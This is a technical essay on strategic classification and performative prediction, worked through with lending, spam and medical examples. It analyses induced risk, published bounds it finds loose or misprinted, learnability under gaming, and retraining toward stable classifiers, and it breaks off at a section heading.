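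The source-optimal threshold accepts levels 2 and above and is wrong about the 20 percent at level 3. Those people are already accepted, so they have no reason to move, and the induced risk is also 0.2. A threshold that accepts only level 4 has a higher source risk, 0.3, because it rejects the qualified people at level 2. But after deployment, everyone at levels 2 and 3 moves up to level 4 and is qualified there, so the induced risk is zero. This example involves no noise or gaming. If the lender could accept exactly levels 2 and 4, both risks would be zero.

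Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated a similar case in two dimensions, where a straight line couldn't separate the positive labels from the negative ones. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way was 50 percent accurate after people responded. Their method eventually reached 100 percent by moving one group of negative cases into a positive region, after which a straight line could separate the rest.

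### Changed base rates

A response can also change the proportion of people with each label, as in replicator dynamics. Chen and colleagues use a version of the learning and steering split for this kind of target shift. Write Err₊ and Err₋ for a classifier's error rates on people with labels +1 and −1. These rates stay the same under target shift. If the share of +1 labels goes from p to p(h), then

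induced risk = source risk + (p(h) − p)(Err₊ − Err₋).

The data become easier to classify if people shift toward the label on which the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the lender must choose between two classifiers. Classifier A correctly classifies 73 percent of both repayers and defaulters. Classifier B correctly classifies 50 percent of repayers and 95 percent of defaulters. As before, each label's share grows in proportion to the classifier's accuracy on it.

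| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on repayers | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Error on defaulters | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Source risk | 0.27 | 0.275 |
| Share of repayers after the response | 50% | 34.5% |
| Induced risk | 0.27 | 0.205 |

A is slightly better than B on the source data. A is equally accurate on both groups, so deploying it changes neither their shares nor its risk. B correctly classifies 95 percent of defaulters but only half of repayers, so deploying it reduces the share of repayers to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.725, or 34.5 percent. Most applicants are then defaulters, whom B classifies well. B's risk falls by 0.155 × 0.45, or about 0.07, which makes it much better than A. B is better than A on any population with fewer than 49 percent repayers.

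Under target shift, a rule that is best on the source data may not be best on other distributions, unlike the Bayes rule in the savings example. When repayers become rarer, a person with a given financial record is less likely to repay, so the lender should be stricter.

The result depends heavily on how people measure success. Substituting the replicator formula for p(h) gives

induced risk = Err − p(1 − p)(Err₊ − Err₋)² / (1 − Err),

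where Err is the source risk. The response can never increase the error under this formula, and it helps most when a classifier is accurate on one label and inaccurate on the other. Taken to the extreme, a lender that approves everyone is right about all repayers and wrong about all defaulters, so the model removes every defaulter in one step and the lender makes no mistakes. Rejecting everyone also has an induced risk of zero. The comparison between A and B is informative only if the class excludes such rules.

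If people instead imitate whichever group the lender approves more often, the ranking reverses. B approves repayers ten times as often as defaulters, so the repayers' share rises to 91 percent. B wrongly rejects half of them, which makes its induced risk 0.46. A's risk is still 0.27 because its error rate is the same for both labels. A is therefore both source-optimal and induced-optimal, even though people respond more strongly than before.

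### When the gap vanishes

The two minimizers coincide if deployment doesn't change the data distribution, so that D(h) = D_S for every h. They also coincide if the change in distribution shifts every candidate's risk by the same amount, because adding a constant doesn't affect the ranking. They can differ even if every classifier induces the same new distribution. For example, if any automated screening, strict or lenient, drives away the same group of fraudsters, the new distribution doesn't depend on the lender's choice, but the best classifier for it may differ from the best one for the old data. This is ordinary domain adaptation, since there is a single target distribution.

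People can respond to the classifier in any way they like without creating a gap if three conditions hold:

- The labels have no noise, so some rule f gives everyone's label exactly.
- The same rule f still gives the label after people move.
- The rule f is in the hypothesis class.

Everyone in D_S and everyone in D(f) has the label f(X), so f makes no mistakes on either distribution. Both risks are zero, the lowest possible value, so f is both source-optimal and induced-optimal.

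Each condition rules out one of the causes already described. Without noise, no level can be harder to predict than another. Keeping f fixed excludes gaming and the changes in P(Y|X) that usually occur when base rates change. The third condition excludes classes that are too small.

Noise alone does not make the two best classifiers differ if there is the same amount everywhere. Suppose the less likely label has probability η at every feature value people can reach. Then any classifier has an error of at least η on any distribution over these values, and the Bayes rule has an error of exactly η on all of them. If the Bayes rule is in the class, it has both the least source risk and the least induced risk. For example, if the repayment rates in the savings example were 10, 90 and 90 percent, accepting M and H would have a risk of 0.1 before and after deployment, and no other rule could have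 a lower induced risk.

The rule f has to be right wherever people can move, even where the source population has nobody. Attias and colleagues prove that a class can contain a classifier with zero source risk while every classifier in it has an induced risk of at least one half. Their earlier construction with a single unqualified point b suggests how this can happen. If the only permitted classifier accepts the whole middle half of the interval, including b, its source risk is zero, but its induced risk is one half once everyone in the outer quarters moves to b. The classifier differs from the true rule only at b, which is enough to break the third condition.

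Even when the conditions hold, f may not be the only induced-optimal classifier. In the threshold example with real improvement, every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 was induced-optimal, so someone who picks 0.7 instead of the source-optimal 0.5 gets the same induced risk.

### Ties and missing minima

Ties on the source data matter more, because classifiers that tie there can have very different induced risks. The coin is one example, since every positive θ had the same error rate before deployment. The last row of the decoupled risks in the savings example is another. Once the lender has accepted only H and the people at M have moved up, nobody is left at M, so the rules that accept and reject people at M both have a risk of 0.07 on these data. But if the lender picks the one that accepts M, people at L will respond, and the error will rise to 0.33 when the population starts from its original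 levels.

The phrase "the gap between h_S* and h_T*" is ambiguous if several classifiers are source-optimal. It is safest to say that the two notions agree if at least one source-optimal classifier is also induced-optimal and, when they differ, to give the highest and lowest induced risks among the tied classifiers.

Many thresholds usually fit a lender's finite sample perfectly, so the lender nearly always has to choose among them. The choice matters when people can really improve, because a threshold slightly too low then causes many errors, while one slightly too high causes none.

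This favors the strictest rule that fits the sample. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies such rules for classes other than thresholds, where they accept the smallest set in the class that is consistent with the training data. It also notes that accepting an unqualified point is harmless if nobody moves there, so a learner can be slightly less cautious than one that must avoid all false acceptances. The case for strictness assumes that people can reach the stricter standard, because a strict rule would reject qualified people who can't.

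Sometimes there is no induced-optimal classifier, because the induced risk can approach a value without reaching it. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a filter gives every spam message a score of 0.3. Legitimate messages have scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9. The filter accepts messages at or above a threshold. Spammers can raise their scores by up to 0.2, while legitimate senders don't react.

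With a threshold of 0.4, the filter makes no mistakes on the source data, but after deployment all the spam gets through and the risk is 0.5. At 0.5, spammers can still just reach the threshold, and the filter also rejects legitimate messages that make up a tenth of all messages, so the risk is 0.6. At 0.51 the spammers give up and the risk is 0.11, and at 0.501 it is 0.101. Lowering the threshold toward 0.5 brings the risk arbitrarily close to 0.1, but at exactly 0.5 the risk jumps to 0.6.

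A finite class always contains a classifier with the lowest induced risk. One also exists if the parameters come from a closed and bounded set, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and the loss changes gradually with both the data and the parameters, because the induced risk is then continuous. The spam example doesn't meet these conditions, since a tiny change in the threshold moves half the data by 0.2 and the 0-1 loss jumps. When no classifier has the lowest risk, one can replace the minimum with the greatest lower bound, here 0.1, and look for a classifier whose risk is within some tolerance of it. With a tolerance of 0.01, any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.51 will do.

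## What source data can say about induced risk

The example of the two towns showed that source data can't determine a classifier's induced risk unless the lender also assumes something about how people respond. Chen and colleagues assume less than a full distribution map. They prove limits on the induced risk that depend only on summary measures of the change, such as how far the new distribution is from the old one or how crowded some features become. Most of these limits are correct but often loose, and two are wrong as printed.

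### From source risk to induced risk

The most general limit adapts a standard argument from domain adaptation. It measures the distance between two distributions by the H-divergence, which depends on the hypothesis class H. Any two classifiers in the class disagree about some people, and how often they disagree can differ between the two distributions. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair:

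d_H(D, D′) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_D(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − P_D′(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|.

Two threshold rules disagree about exactly the people between their thresholds. For threshold rules, half the H-divergence is therefore the largest change in the share of people in any one interval.

Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues is

Err_{D(h)}(h) ≤ Err_{D_S}(h) + λ + ½ d_H(D_S, D(h)),

where λ is the lowest total of source risk and risk on D(h) that any single classifier in the class achieves. To prove it, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. On D(h), h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Switching from D(h) to D_S changes how often they disagree by at most ½d_H. On D_S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the two error rates of g, which sum to λ, plus the source risk of h and ½d_H.

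In the threshold example with gaming, people had features spread evenly from 0 to 1, were qualified from 0.5 upward, and could move up by 0.2. Each threshold in the table below empties an interval of length 0.2, so ½d_H is 0.2 in every row.

| Threshold | Source risk | λ | ½d_H | Upper bound | Induced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
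| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

(In the first row, no threshold has a total error of exactly 0, but thresholds just above 0.5 come arbitrarily close.)

The bound is exact for a threshold of 0.5, but a lender that chose the threshold with the lowest bound would pick the worst of the three. The divergence counts all movement as potentially harmful, but the qualified people who move up to 0.7 remove the lender's errors. Swapping the two distributions in the proof also gives a lower bound, Err_{D_S}(h) − λ − ½d_H. For a threshold of 0.7 this is 0, so the lender learns that the induced risk is between 0 and 0.4.

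Chen and colleagues also bound how far a classifier's induced risk exceeds the minimum, using the divergence between D(h) and D(h_T*). With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the bound is 0.5, while the true excess is 0.2.

In ordinary domain adaptation, researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabeled records of the new population. A lender has no such records before deployment, and estimating λ also requires labels. Chen and colleagues suggest assuming a response model, or taking the worst case over several. But a lender with a complete response model can simulate the induced risk directly and doesn't need a bound. The theorem is more useful to someone who can estimate roughly how many people will move but not where they will go, and who has reason to think one classifier would do well on both distributions.

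### A floor under the larger risk

Suppose the share of applicants who would repay rises from 40 to 60 percent after deployment, while the lender approves 50 percent both times. However good its data are, the lender must wrongly approve at least 10 percent of applicants before deployment and wrongly reject at least 10 percent after it.

Theorem 3.3 generalizes this example:

max{Err_{D_S}(h), Err_{D(h)}(h)} ≥ ½ (change in the share of +1 labels − change in the share accepted).

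Chen and colleagues write the changes in the labels and in the decisions as total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a label or decision with two values, it is the change in the share of one value. The proof uses the fact that the share accepted and the share of +1 labels can't differ by more than the error rate. If the labels shift by more than the decisions do, the error rates on the source and induced data must add up to at least the difference between the two shifts, so the larger error rate is at least half that difference.

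Corollary 3.4 replaces the change in the share accepted with the total variation distance between the old and new features. This can only lower the bound, since the share accepted can't change by more than the distribution of features does. According to the paper, the corollary's advantage is that it uses values "computable without actually deploying the classifier", but both remaining terms still depend on the induced distribution, one through its labels and the other through its features.

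The corollary also gives no information under covariate shift. If 10 percent of people change their features and P(Y|X) stays fixed, the share of +1 labels changes by at most 10 percentage points, because no one's chance of a +1 label can change by more than 1. The change in labels therefore can't exceed the change in features, so the corollary's lower bound is zero or negative. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which Chen and colleagues also use to derive the corollary.

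Theorem 3.3 can give a positive lower bound under covariate shift, and Theorem 4.6 lists three conditions that guarantee one. The paper's model of strategic response never meets the third condition. In that model, everyone who moves successfully goes from rejected to accepted, so the share of people accepted rises by the full share who move, and the share who are qualified can't rise by more than that. A positive lower bound requires people to become more or less qualified without a matching change in the lender's decisions.

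### Reweighting the source data

Covariate shift makes a more precise calculation possible. Let ω_x(h) be the weight at x, the new density of people there divided by the old. Then for any loss,

E_{D(h)}[ℓ(h; X, Y)] = E_{D_S}[ω_X(h) · ℓ(h; X, Y)].

This importance-weight identity follows from one substitution. After deployment, the joint density at (x, y) is P(y|x) times the new density of x, and the new density of x is ω_x(h) times the old one. The identity requires that people move only to features that already occur in the source population, because otherwise there are no old records to reweight.

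In the savings example, we can compute the induced risk for the lender that accepts only H by multiplying each level's share of the source population by its error rate and its weight, then adding the products. This gives 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.07, the same value as before.

The identity gives an upper bound on induced risk. If no feature value becomes more than W times as common after deployment, each mistake has a weight of at most W, and the induced risk is at most W times the source risk. In Chen and colleagues' model of strategic response, the weights never exceed 2, whatever people's budget, so a rule that is wrong about 1 percent of the source population would be wrong about at most 2 percent after deployment. The bound requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed, so it does not apply to gaming.

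Training with the weights is harder because they change with every candidate classifier. Chen and colleagues point out that the weighted loss may not be convex even if the weight and the loss both are. In their example, a classifier's score s gives a weight of 2s and, for a qualified person, a loss of ½(1 − s)². The product, s(1 − s)², is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 and positive in between, so it is not convex. They show that the weighted loss is convex if the weight and the loss are both convex and rise and fall together.

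### How much worse the source-optimal classifier can be

Theorem 4.2 uses the weights to limit the cost of deploying the source-optimal classifier under covariate shift:

Err_{D(h_S*)}(h_S*) − Err_{D(h_T*)}(h_T*) ≤ √Err_{D_S}(h_T*) · (√Var(ω_X(h_S*)) + √Var(ω_X(h_T*))).

A classifier's induced risk equals its source risk plus the covariance between the weights and its mistakes. The source risk of h_S* is no higher than that of h_T*, so any excess in its induced risk over that of h_T* must come from the covariances. A covariance is at most the product of the two variables' standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise is at most the square root of the error rate. Replacing the source risk of h_S* in this bound with that of h_T*, which is at least as large, gives the theorem.

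The gap is therefore zero if h_T* makes no mistakes on the source data, which agrees with the noiseless case in the previous section. With noise, the bound can be very loose. In the savings example, the variance of the weights is 0.8 when the lender accepts M and H, and 1.2 when it accepts only H. The source risk of h_T* is 0.29, so the bound is √0.29 × (√0.8 + √1.2), or 1.07. This is larger than 1, the most that any two risks can differ, while the true gap is 0.26.

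Much of the bound's looseness comes from treating chance mistakes as if they could be related to where people move. The lender can't tell which people at M will repay, and this uncertainty increases the standard deviation of its mistakes without affecting the covariance. Replacing each individual mistake with the error rate at that person's level lowers the bound to 0.42. Including the known difference of 0.08 between the two source risks lowers it to 0.34.

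The theorem's bound is also loose for the strategic response it was meant to illustrate. Suppose a person with feature x is qualified with probability x, and the budget B is 0.2. The source-optimal threshold is then 0.5 and the induced-optimal threshold is 0.6, with induced risks of 0.25 and 0.24. The theorem allows a gap of up to 0.37 between these risks, but the actual gap is 0.01.

Proposition 4.7 specializes the theorem to this model. Each set of weights has a variance of 2B/3, so the sum in brackets is twice √(2B/3), and the bound should be

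2 √((2B/3) · Err_{D_S}(h_T*)).

The printed version of the proposition omits the factor of 2, which makes it false. Suppose everyone at or above 0.5 is qualified, B is 0.1, and the lender may use only the thresholds 0.4 and 0.61. Their source risks are 0.10 and 0.11, so 0.4 is source-optimal. If the lender deploys 0.4, people move to just above that threshold, where the lender wrongly accepts them, and the threshold's risk rises to 0.15. If it deploys 0.61, many of the people it wrongly rejected move above the threshold, and the risk falls to 0.06. The gap between these two risks is 0.09, which exceeds the printed bound of about 0.086 but is within the corrected bound of 0.17.

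Chen and colleagues add that one can use the proposition without knowing the distribution map, by calculating the source risk of an estimated h_T*, but estimating h_T* would normally require the map. The proof also works with any other classifier in place of h_T*, so a lender can at least compare h_S* with a particular alternative if it knows how much each would change the distribution of features.

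### Bounds under target shift

Under target shift, a classifier's error rates on repayers and on defaulters stay the same. If the share of repayers goes from p to p(h), the share accepted changes by |p(h) − p| · |TPR − FPR|, where FPR is the fraction of defaulters whom the lender approves. The floor from Theorem 3.3 becomes Theorem 5.2:

max{Err_{D_S}(h), Err_{D(h)}(h)} ≥ ½ |p(h) − p| · (1 − |TPR − FPR|).

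Under replicator dynamics, the share of repayers rose from 63 to 72 percent when the lender approved applicants with low or middle debt. The lender approved 86 percent of repayers and 43 percent of defaulters, so the floor is ½ × 0.09 × 0.575, or 0.026. The actual risk was 0.25 before deployment and 0.22 after. The floor holds but adds little, because anyone who knows the quantities in the formula can calculate both risks exactly.

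Theorem 5.1 bounds the excess induced risk of h_S* under target shift. The bound is the difference between p(h_S*) and p(h_T*), plus (1 + p) times the sum of the two classifiers' differences in TPR and FPR. For classifiers A and B in the previous section, the bound is 0.83, while the actual excess risk is 0.065.

Proposition 5.3 tries to bound the first part, |p(h_S*) − p(h_T*)|, for replicator dynamics. It prints the limit as

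p · |Err_{D_S}(h_S*) − Err_{D_S}(h_T*)| · |TPR(h_S*) − TPR(h_T*)| / (Err_{D_S}(h_S*) · Err_{D_S}(h_T*)).

The proof has (1 − Err)(1 − Err) in the denominator instead. The printed version probably comes from an appendix that mistakenly gives the average fitness as Err instead of the accuracy, 1 − Err. The numerator is also wrong, because it multiplies two differences that it should add. For A and B, the shares of repayers after deployment differ by 0.155, which exceeds both the printed limit of 0.008 and the proof's limit of 0.001. Adding the differences and using the corrected denominator gives a valid limit of 0.22.

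Chen and colleagues conclude from the proposition that the lender can evaluate the gap from source data alone. This holds despite the errors, because replicator dynamics gives p(h) = p · TPR / (1 − Err), and the lender can measure p, TPR and Err on source data. The lender can therefore calculate each candidate's induced risk and choose the candidate with the lowest. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to choose thresholds this way, with several versions of fitness. In each simulated setting, the resulting classifier was more accurate than the source-optimal one. The method requires knowing what counts as success for each group, since that determined whether A or B was better.

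### Experiments with simulated reactions

To see how tight their bounds are in practice, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic model on source data and considered every possible cutoff on its score. They used the source data to find the cutoff with the lowest source risk, and simulated a response to each cutoff to find the one with the lowest induced risk.

Some of the populations came from causal graphs, which specify how each variable depends on others. In the covariate-shift simulations, accepted people's features did not change, while the first feature of rejected people fell by a fixed amount. Low values of this feature were associated with being unqualified, so rejected people moved in roughly the opposite direction from applicants trying to get accepted. In the target-shift simulations, a person's chance of being qualified after deployment depended on their earlier label and the classifier's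 decision.

Another experiment used FICO data with over 300,000 credit score records. Chen and colleagues took the score distributions of four demographic groups and drew a sample with equal numbers from each. The real data supplied only these starting scores. Equations generated the features the lender saw, whether each person repaid, and how the score changed. The decision could change a score by about 1 percent and repayment by about half a percent. At each step, Chen and colleagues deployed the source-optimal classifier for the current population, updated the scores, and used the result as the next step's source population.

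The source-optimal classifier had a higher induced risk than the induced-optimal one throughout. The gap between them can't be negative by definition, so the experiments show only that it wasn't zero. The upper bound for target shift had the same order of magnitude as the gap, but the one for covariate shift was relatively loose. The floors were also of the right order of magnitude, except in one target-shift dataset. In additional runs on the FICO data, penalizing large weights during training, a common defense against overfitting, did not noticeably shrink the gap.

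These experiments can't show how large the gap is for real borrowers, because its size depends on reactions the researchers invented. They also can't show how tight the bounds would be with other reactions, as the savings example illustrates. Chen and colleagues describe their contributions as mostly theoretical and propose collecting data on how people really respond.

### Learning when the response is known

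Even with the right response model, a lender has only a sample of the source population, and learning theory describes how large that sample must be. A hypothesis class is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very likely return a classifier whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. The required sample grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold that accepts the lower of two points must also accept the higher.

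In *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, Zhang and Conitzer (2021) apply this theory to gaming. They describe the response by a list of which feature values can pass for which others, and assume the lender knows the list and has a sample from before anyone responds. In one of their examples, half the people are at x₁ and unqualified, half are at x₂ and qualified, and nobody is at x₃. People at x₁ can pass for x₂, and people at x₂ can pass for x₃. A classifier trained in the ordinary way accepts x₂ and rejects x₁, so after deployment it accepts everyone and is wrong half the time. A classifier that accepts only x₃ makes no mistakes, because only the qualified people can pass for x₃.

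Nothing in ordinary training favors that rule, because there are no examples at x₃. Zhang and Conitzer's method finds it by replacing each person in the sample with the most favorable version of that person, counting each classifier's mistakes, and choosing the classifier with the fewest. The lender is in effect choosing among "effective classifiers", which map a person's original features to whether that person ends up accepted. Zhang and Conitzer prove that the sample size needed depends on the VC dimension of these effective classifiers rather than that of the original class.

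Gaming can make this dimension smaller. Suppose customers can hide savings but can't invent them, and the lender may accept any set of savings levels. The class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension. But anyone with more savings than the lowest accepted level can hide the excess and be accepted, so every rule acts as a threshold, and the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1.

The dimension can also grow. Suppose there are three kinds of applicants and eight certificates, one for each group of kinds, and each certificate is available only to its group. Each rule accepts only one certificate, so the original class has a VC dimension of 1. But the lender can accept any combination of the three kinds by choosing the matching certificate, so the effective dimension is at least 3. The same construction works for any number of kinds. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*,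 a 2026 paper, shows that strategic behavior can make a learnable class unlearnable even when the costs are very simple, and that suitable geometric structure restores learnability.

Zhang and Conitzer also study rules that give nobody a reason to pretend. The number of samples needed to learn such a rule has an upper bound that depends on who can pass for whom, not on the hypothesis class. If passing is transitive, so that anyone who can pass for someone in two steps can also do it in one, the lender can do as well with these rules as with any others. Passing isn't transitive in the threshold example, since a person at 0.4 can reach 0.8 in two steps but not in one. There, any rule that gives nobody a reason to move up is wrong about at least half the population, while the threshold of 0.7 makes no mistakes.

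These results assume that people keep their old labels. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a class of classifiers can satisfy the dimension condition for learning under gaming and still not be learnable when people improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that linear classifiers can be learned when both gaming and improvement occur, with a sample size proportional to the number of features.

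### Learning when only the labels respond

Kirev and colleagues study the case in which a prediction changes a person's chance of a +1 label by a known linear formula. They show that the lender can then estimate any classifier's induced risk from source data without bias, and that every class learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable.

Their medical example, in which a pessimistic prognosis raises the chance of progression from p to p + 0.5(1 − p), shows why. If a patient's disease didn't progress in the source data, a prediction of progression would have made it progress half the time, so that prediction counts as half a mistake. If the disease did progress, an optimistic prediction counts as a full mistake and a pessimistic one as none. The average of these counts estimates the induced risk. Each combination of label and prediction has its own weight, as in the earlier example where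 a default cost four times as much as a rejected customer.

Induced risk depends on the strength of the effect, which can't be learned from source data. Suppose the 0.5 in the formula could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and p is one third. Predicting progression is then wrong between 27 and 40 percent of the time, and predicting remission is wrong 33 percent of the time. No number of source records can show which prediction is better. Kirev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the lender knows the four constants in their formula only to within intervals of total length ε, then for any learning method there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, the method's induced risk exceeds the minimum by at least ε/4. With enough data, using the midpoints of the intervals keeps the excess to at most about ε.

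They also extend their result to responses that change features. The extension requires a limit on how much more common any combination of features and label can become, and it requires the change at each point to depend on the classifier only through its decision there. They added the second condition in a revision, after a reviewer found an error in the original proof.

The extra condition lets features respond very little to the classifier. If the lender raises a threshold from 0.60 to 0.61, the decision changes only for people between the two, so the condition fixes the density everywhere else. Since the density must still integrate to 1, the share of people in between can't change either. The same argument applies to any two thresholds, so the features may shift after deployment, but not in a way that depends on which threshold the lender chose. This rules out applicants who change their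 features to pass the threshold.

### One deployment with unknown costs

A lender may know that applicants will game a rule without knowing how much each change costs them. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) study a lender that must commit to one linear classifier without seeing any responses. They prove that if the assumed costs differ at all from the true ones, there is a population for which the classifier's error is very high.

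A version with thresholds shows how the proof works. Suppose 90 percent of people are at 0.49 and unqualified, and 10 percent are at 0.51 and qualified. If people can move up by 0.20, a threshold of 0.70 separates them perfectly, because the qualified can reach 0.71 and the unqualified only 0.69. If they can move up by 0.25, the lender needs a threshold of about 0.75. A lender that assumes 0.20 when the truth is 0.25 accepts everyone and is wrong 90 percent of the time. One that assumes 0.25 when the truth is 0.20 rejects everyone and is wrong 10 percent of the time.

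Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make the same construction in any number of dimensions by placing the two groups on parallel planes. For any two different sets of costs, they put the planes so close together that no classifier can be right under both. The smaller group can be any size, so if the groups are equal, either mistake gives an error of one half.

Overestimating people's ability to move is risky because qualified people may be unable to reach the resulting stricter threshold.

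This worst case puts everyone right next to the boundary. If people are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, a lender that uses a cutoff of 0.70 when people can move by 0.25 has an induced risk of only 0.05. The induced risk is then proportional to the lender's error about how far people can move.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyze a less contrived population, two equally large groups with normally distributed features. Suppose the group means are 2 apart along the direction that matters to the classifier, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. A lender that correctly predicts how far people will move is wrong 2.3 percent of the time. By their formula, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, but one that is off by 1 adds 23 points.

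A small error about the cost of changing a feature can cause a large error about how far applicants can move it, especially when the feature is cheap to change. If acceptance is worth $100 to an applicant and raising a feature by one point costs $1, the applicant can afford to raise it by 100 points. At $2 a point, the applicant can afford only 50. Such errors can also add up over many features. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's calculations, the classifier's added error grew toward one half as the number of features increased.

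Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose specifying a set of plausible costs and choosing the classifier whose worst loss over the set is lowest. A linear classifier gives each person a score, and the costs matter only through the largest amount by which anyone can raise that score, so finding the worst costs means searching over a single number. They add this amount to everyone's score and apply the hinge loss, a standard upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The resulting loss isn't convex, but they prove that adding a penalty proportional to the largest possible score increase makes it convex. Their algorithms approach the best worst-case value of the penalized loss, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps.

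This approach works well when the population is spread out. If people can move by between 0.20 and 0.25 in the uniform example, a threshold of 0.725 has an induced risk of at most 0.025. It can't help when the two groups are at 0.49 and 0.51, where the lowest possible worst-case error is 10 percent, the same as the error from rejecting everyone.

The guarantee covers only costs inside the chosen set, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld leave open what happens outside it. A wider set is safer but gives a weaker guarantee. If the farthest people can move in the uniform example is somewhere between 0 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.7 has the lowest worst-case induced risk, which is 0.2. The source-optimal threshold of 0.5 has a worst case of 0.4.

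## What retraining finds, and how to look for the minimum

Once a lender has deployed a rule, it can see how people respond to that rule from their new applications. The lender then usually retrains, which means fitting a new rule to the new data, deploying it, and repeating when the data change again. Retraining can settle on a rule that further retraining would not change, but that rule may still have a high induced risk.

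### Stable classifiers

A classifier h is stable if no other classifier in the class does better on the data that h induces:

Err_{D(h)}(h) ≤ Err_{D(h)}(h′) for every h′ in H.

The condition for the induced-optimal classifier tests each rival on the rival's own data:

Err_{D(h_T*)}(h_T*) ≤ Err_{D(h′)}(h′) for every h′ in H.

A lender can check whether h is stable by deploying it once, finding the best classifier on the resulting data, and seeing whether that classifier beats h on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality is harder to certify, because these data generally don't show how any other classifier would do after its own deployment. In the game of Jury and Contestant, stability corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only their own move. The induced-optimal classifier is the best one for Jury to commit to, given that Contestant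 will respond.

A rule can pass the stability check even when another rule would have a much lower error once deployed. In the savings example, the lender that accepts people at levels M and H has an error of 0.33 after they respond, and no other rule does better on the resulting data. If the lender keeps its current rule in case of a tie, retraining returns the same rule every time, and the lender never discovers that accepting only H would reduce its error to 0.07. The Bayes rule passes the check whenever P(Y|X) stays fixed and the class contains that rule, since no other rule can then beat it on any induced data.

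### Forecasts that come true

The idea of a stable prediction goes back to 1954. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast of prices can be correct even though it changes what people do, and Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts.

Let ŷ be the forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate gets once the forecast is public. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The three economists showed that a correct forecast exists if R is continuous. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least 0 when ŷ is 0 and at most 0 when ŷ is 1. Since this difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some ŷ from 0 to 1.

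For example, suppose that some voters like to support an underdog, and that R(ŷ) = 0.7 − 0.2ŷ. If a pollster forecasts 60 percent, the candidate gets 58 percent. A forecast of 58.3 percent comes true.

In this setting the forecast fully determines the outcome, so a forecast that comes true has no error and is therefore optimal. In machine learning, a model can be stable without being optimal, because people with the same features can have different outcomes and the model class may not contain a perfect rule.

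A stable model may not exist if the response is discontinuous. In the example where the outcome is 1 whenever θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, predicting 0 makes the outcome 1 and predicting 1 makes it 0, so retraining under squared loss alternates between the two forever.

### Retraining the coin and the threshold

Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized form of retraining "repeated risk minimization". In each round, the learner finds, without sampling error, the model with the least risk on the distribution that the previous model induced.

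In the coin example, after the bank deploys θ, the true probability of default is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, so the model that fits the new data best is μ + εθ. A stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, this is about 0.267.

| Model | θ | Induced risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source-optimal | 0.2 | 0.190 |
| After one round of retraining | 0.25 | 0.181 |
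| After two rounds | 0.2625 | 0.179 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.179 |
| Induced-optimal | 0.4 | 0.170 |

Retraining helps here, removing a little over half of the source-optimal model's excess risk. The stable model also correctly predicts that 76.7 percent of borrowers with X = 1 will default. But if the bank started with the induced-optimal model, retraining would make it worse. That model forecasts a 90 percent default rate where the true rate is 80 percent, so retraining moves θ to 0.3, then to 0.275, and on toward 0.267.

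In the threshold example with gaming, retraining does worse. Suppose the lender can choose thresholds in steps of 0.01, starts with the source-optimal 0.50, and keeps its current threshold in a tie. Everyone who started between 0.30 and 0.50 is unqualified and moves to exactly 0.50. A threshold of 0.51 would reject them all, and its only mistakes on these data would be rejecting the few qualified people between 0.50 and 0.51, so the lender expects an error of 0.01. But after it deploys 0.51, nearly all of the same unqualified people move up to 0.51, and the error is 0.19.

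| Deployed threshold | Its induced risk | Error of the next threshold up, on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At 0.60, half the people gathered at the threshold are qualified, so rejecting them all no longer reduces the error. Retraining stops there after ten rounds, with an induced risk of 0.10, although a threshold of 0.70 has an induced risk of zero. Every threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 is stable, and a lender that starts with a low threshold stops at the first stable one it reaches, which has the highest induced risk in that range.

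Whether retraining settles also depends on how the lender breaks ties. On the data induced by 0.60, all thresholds from 0.40 to 0.60 make the same decisions, because nobody is left in between. A lender that always chose the lowest tied threshold would drop to 0.40, go back to 0.50, climb to 0.60 again, and never settle.

### When retraining converges

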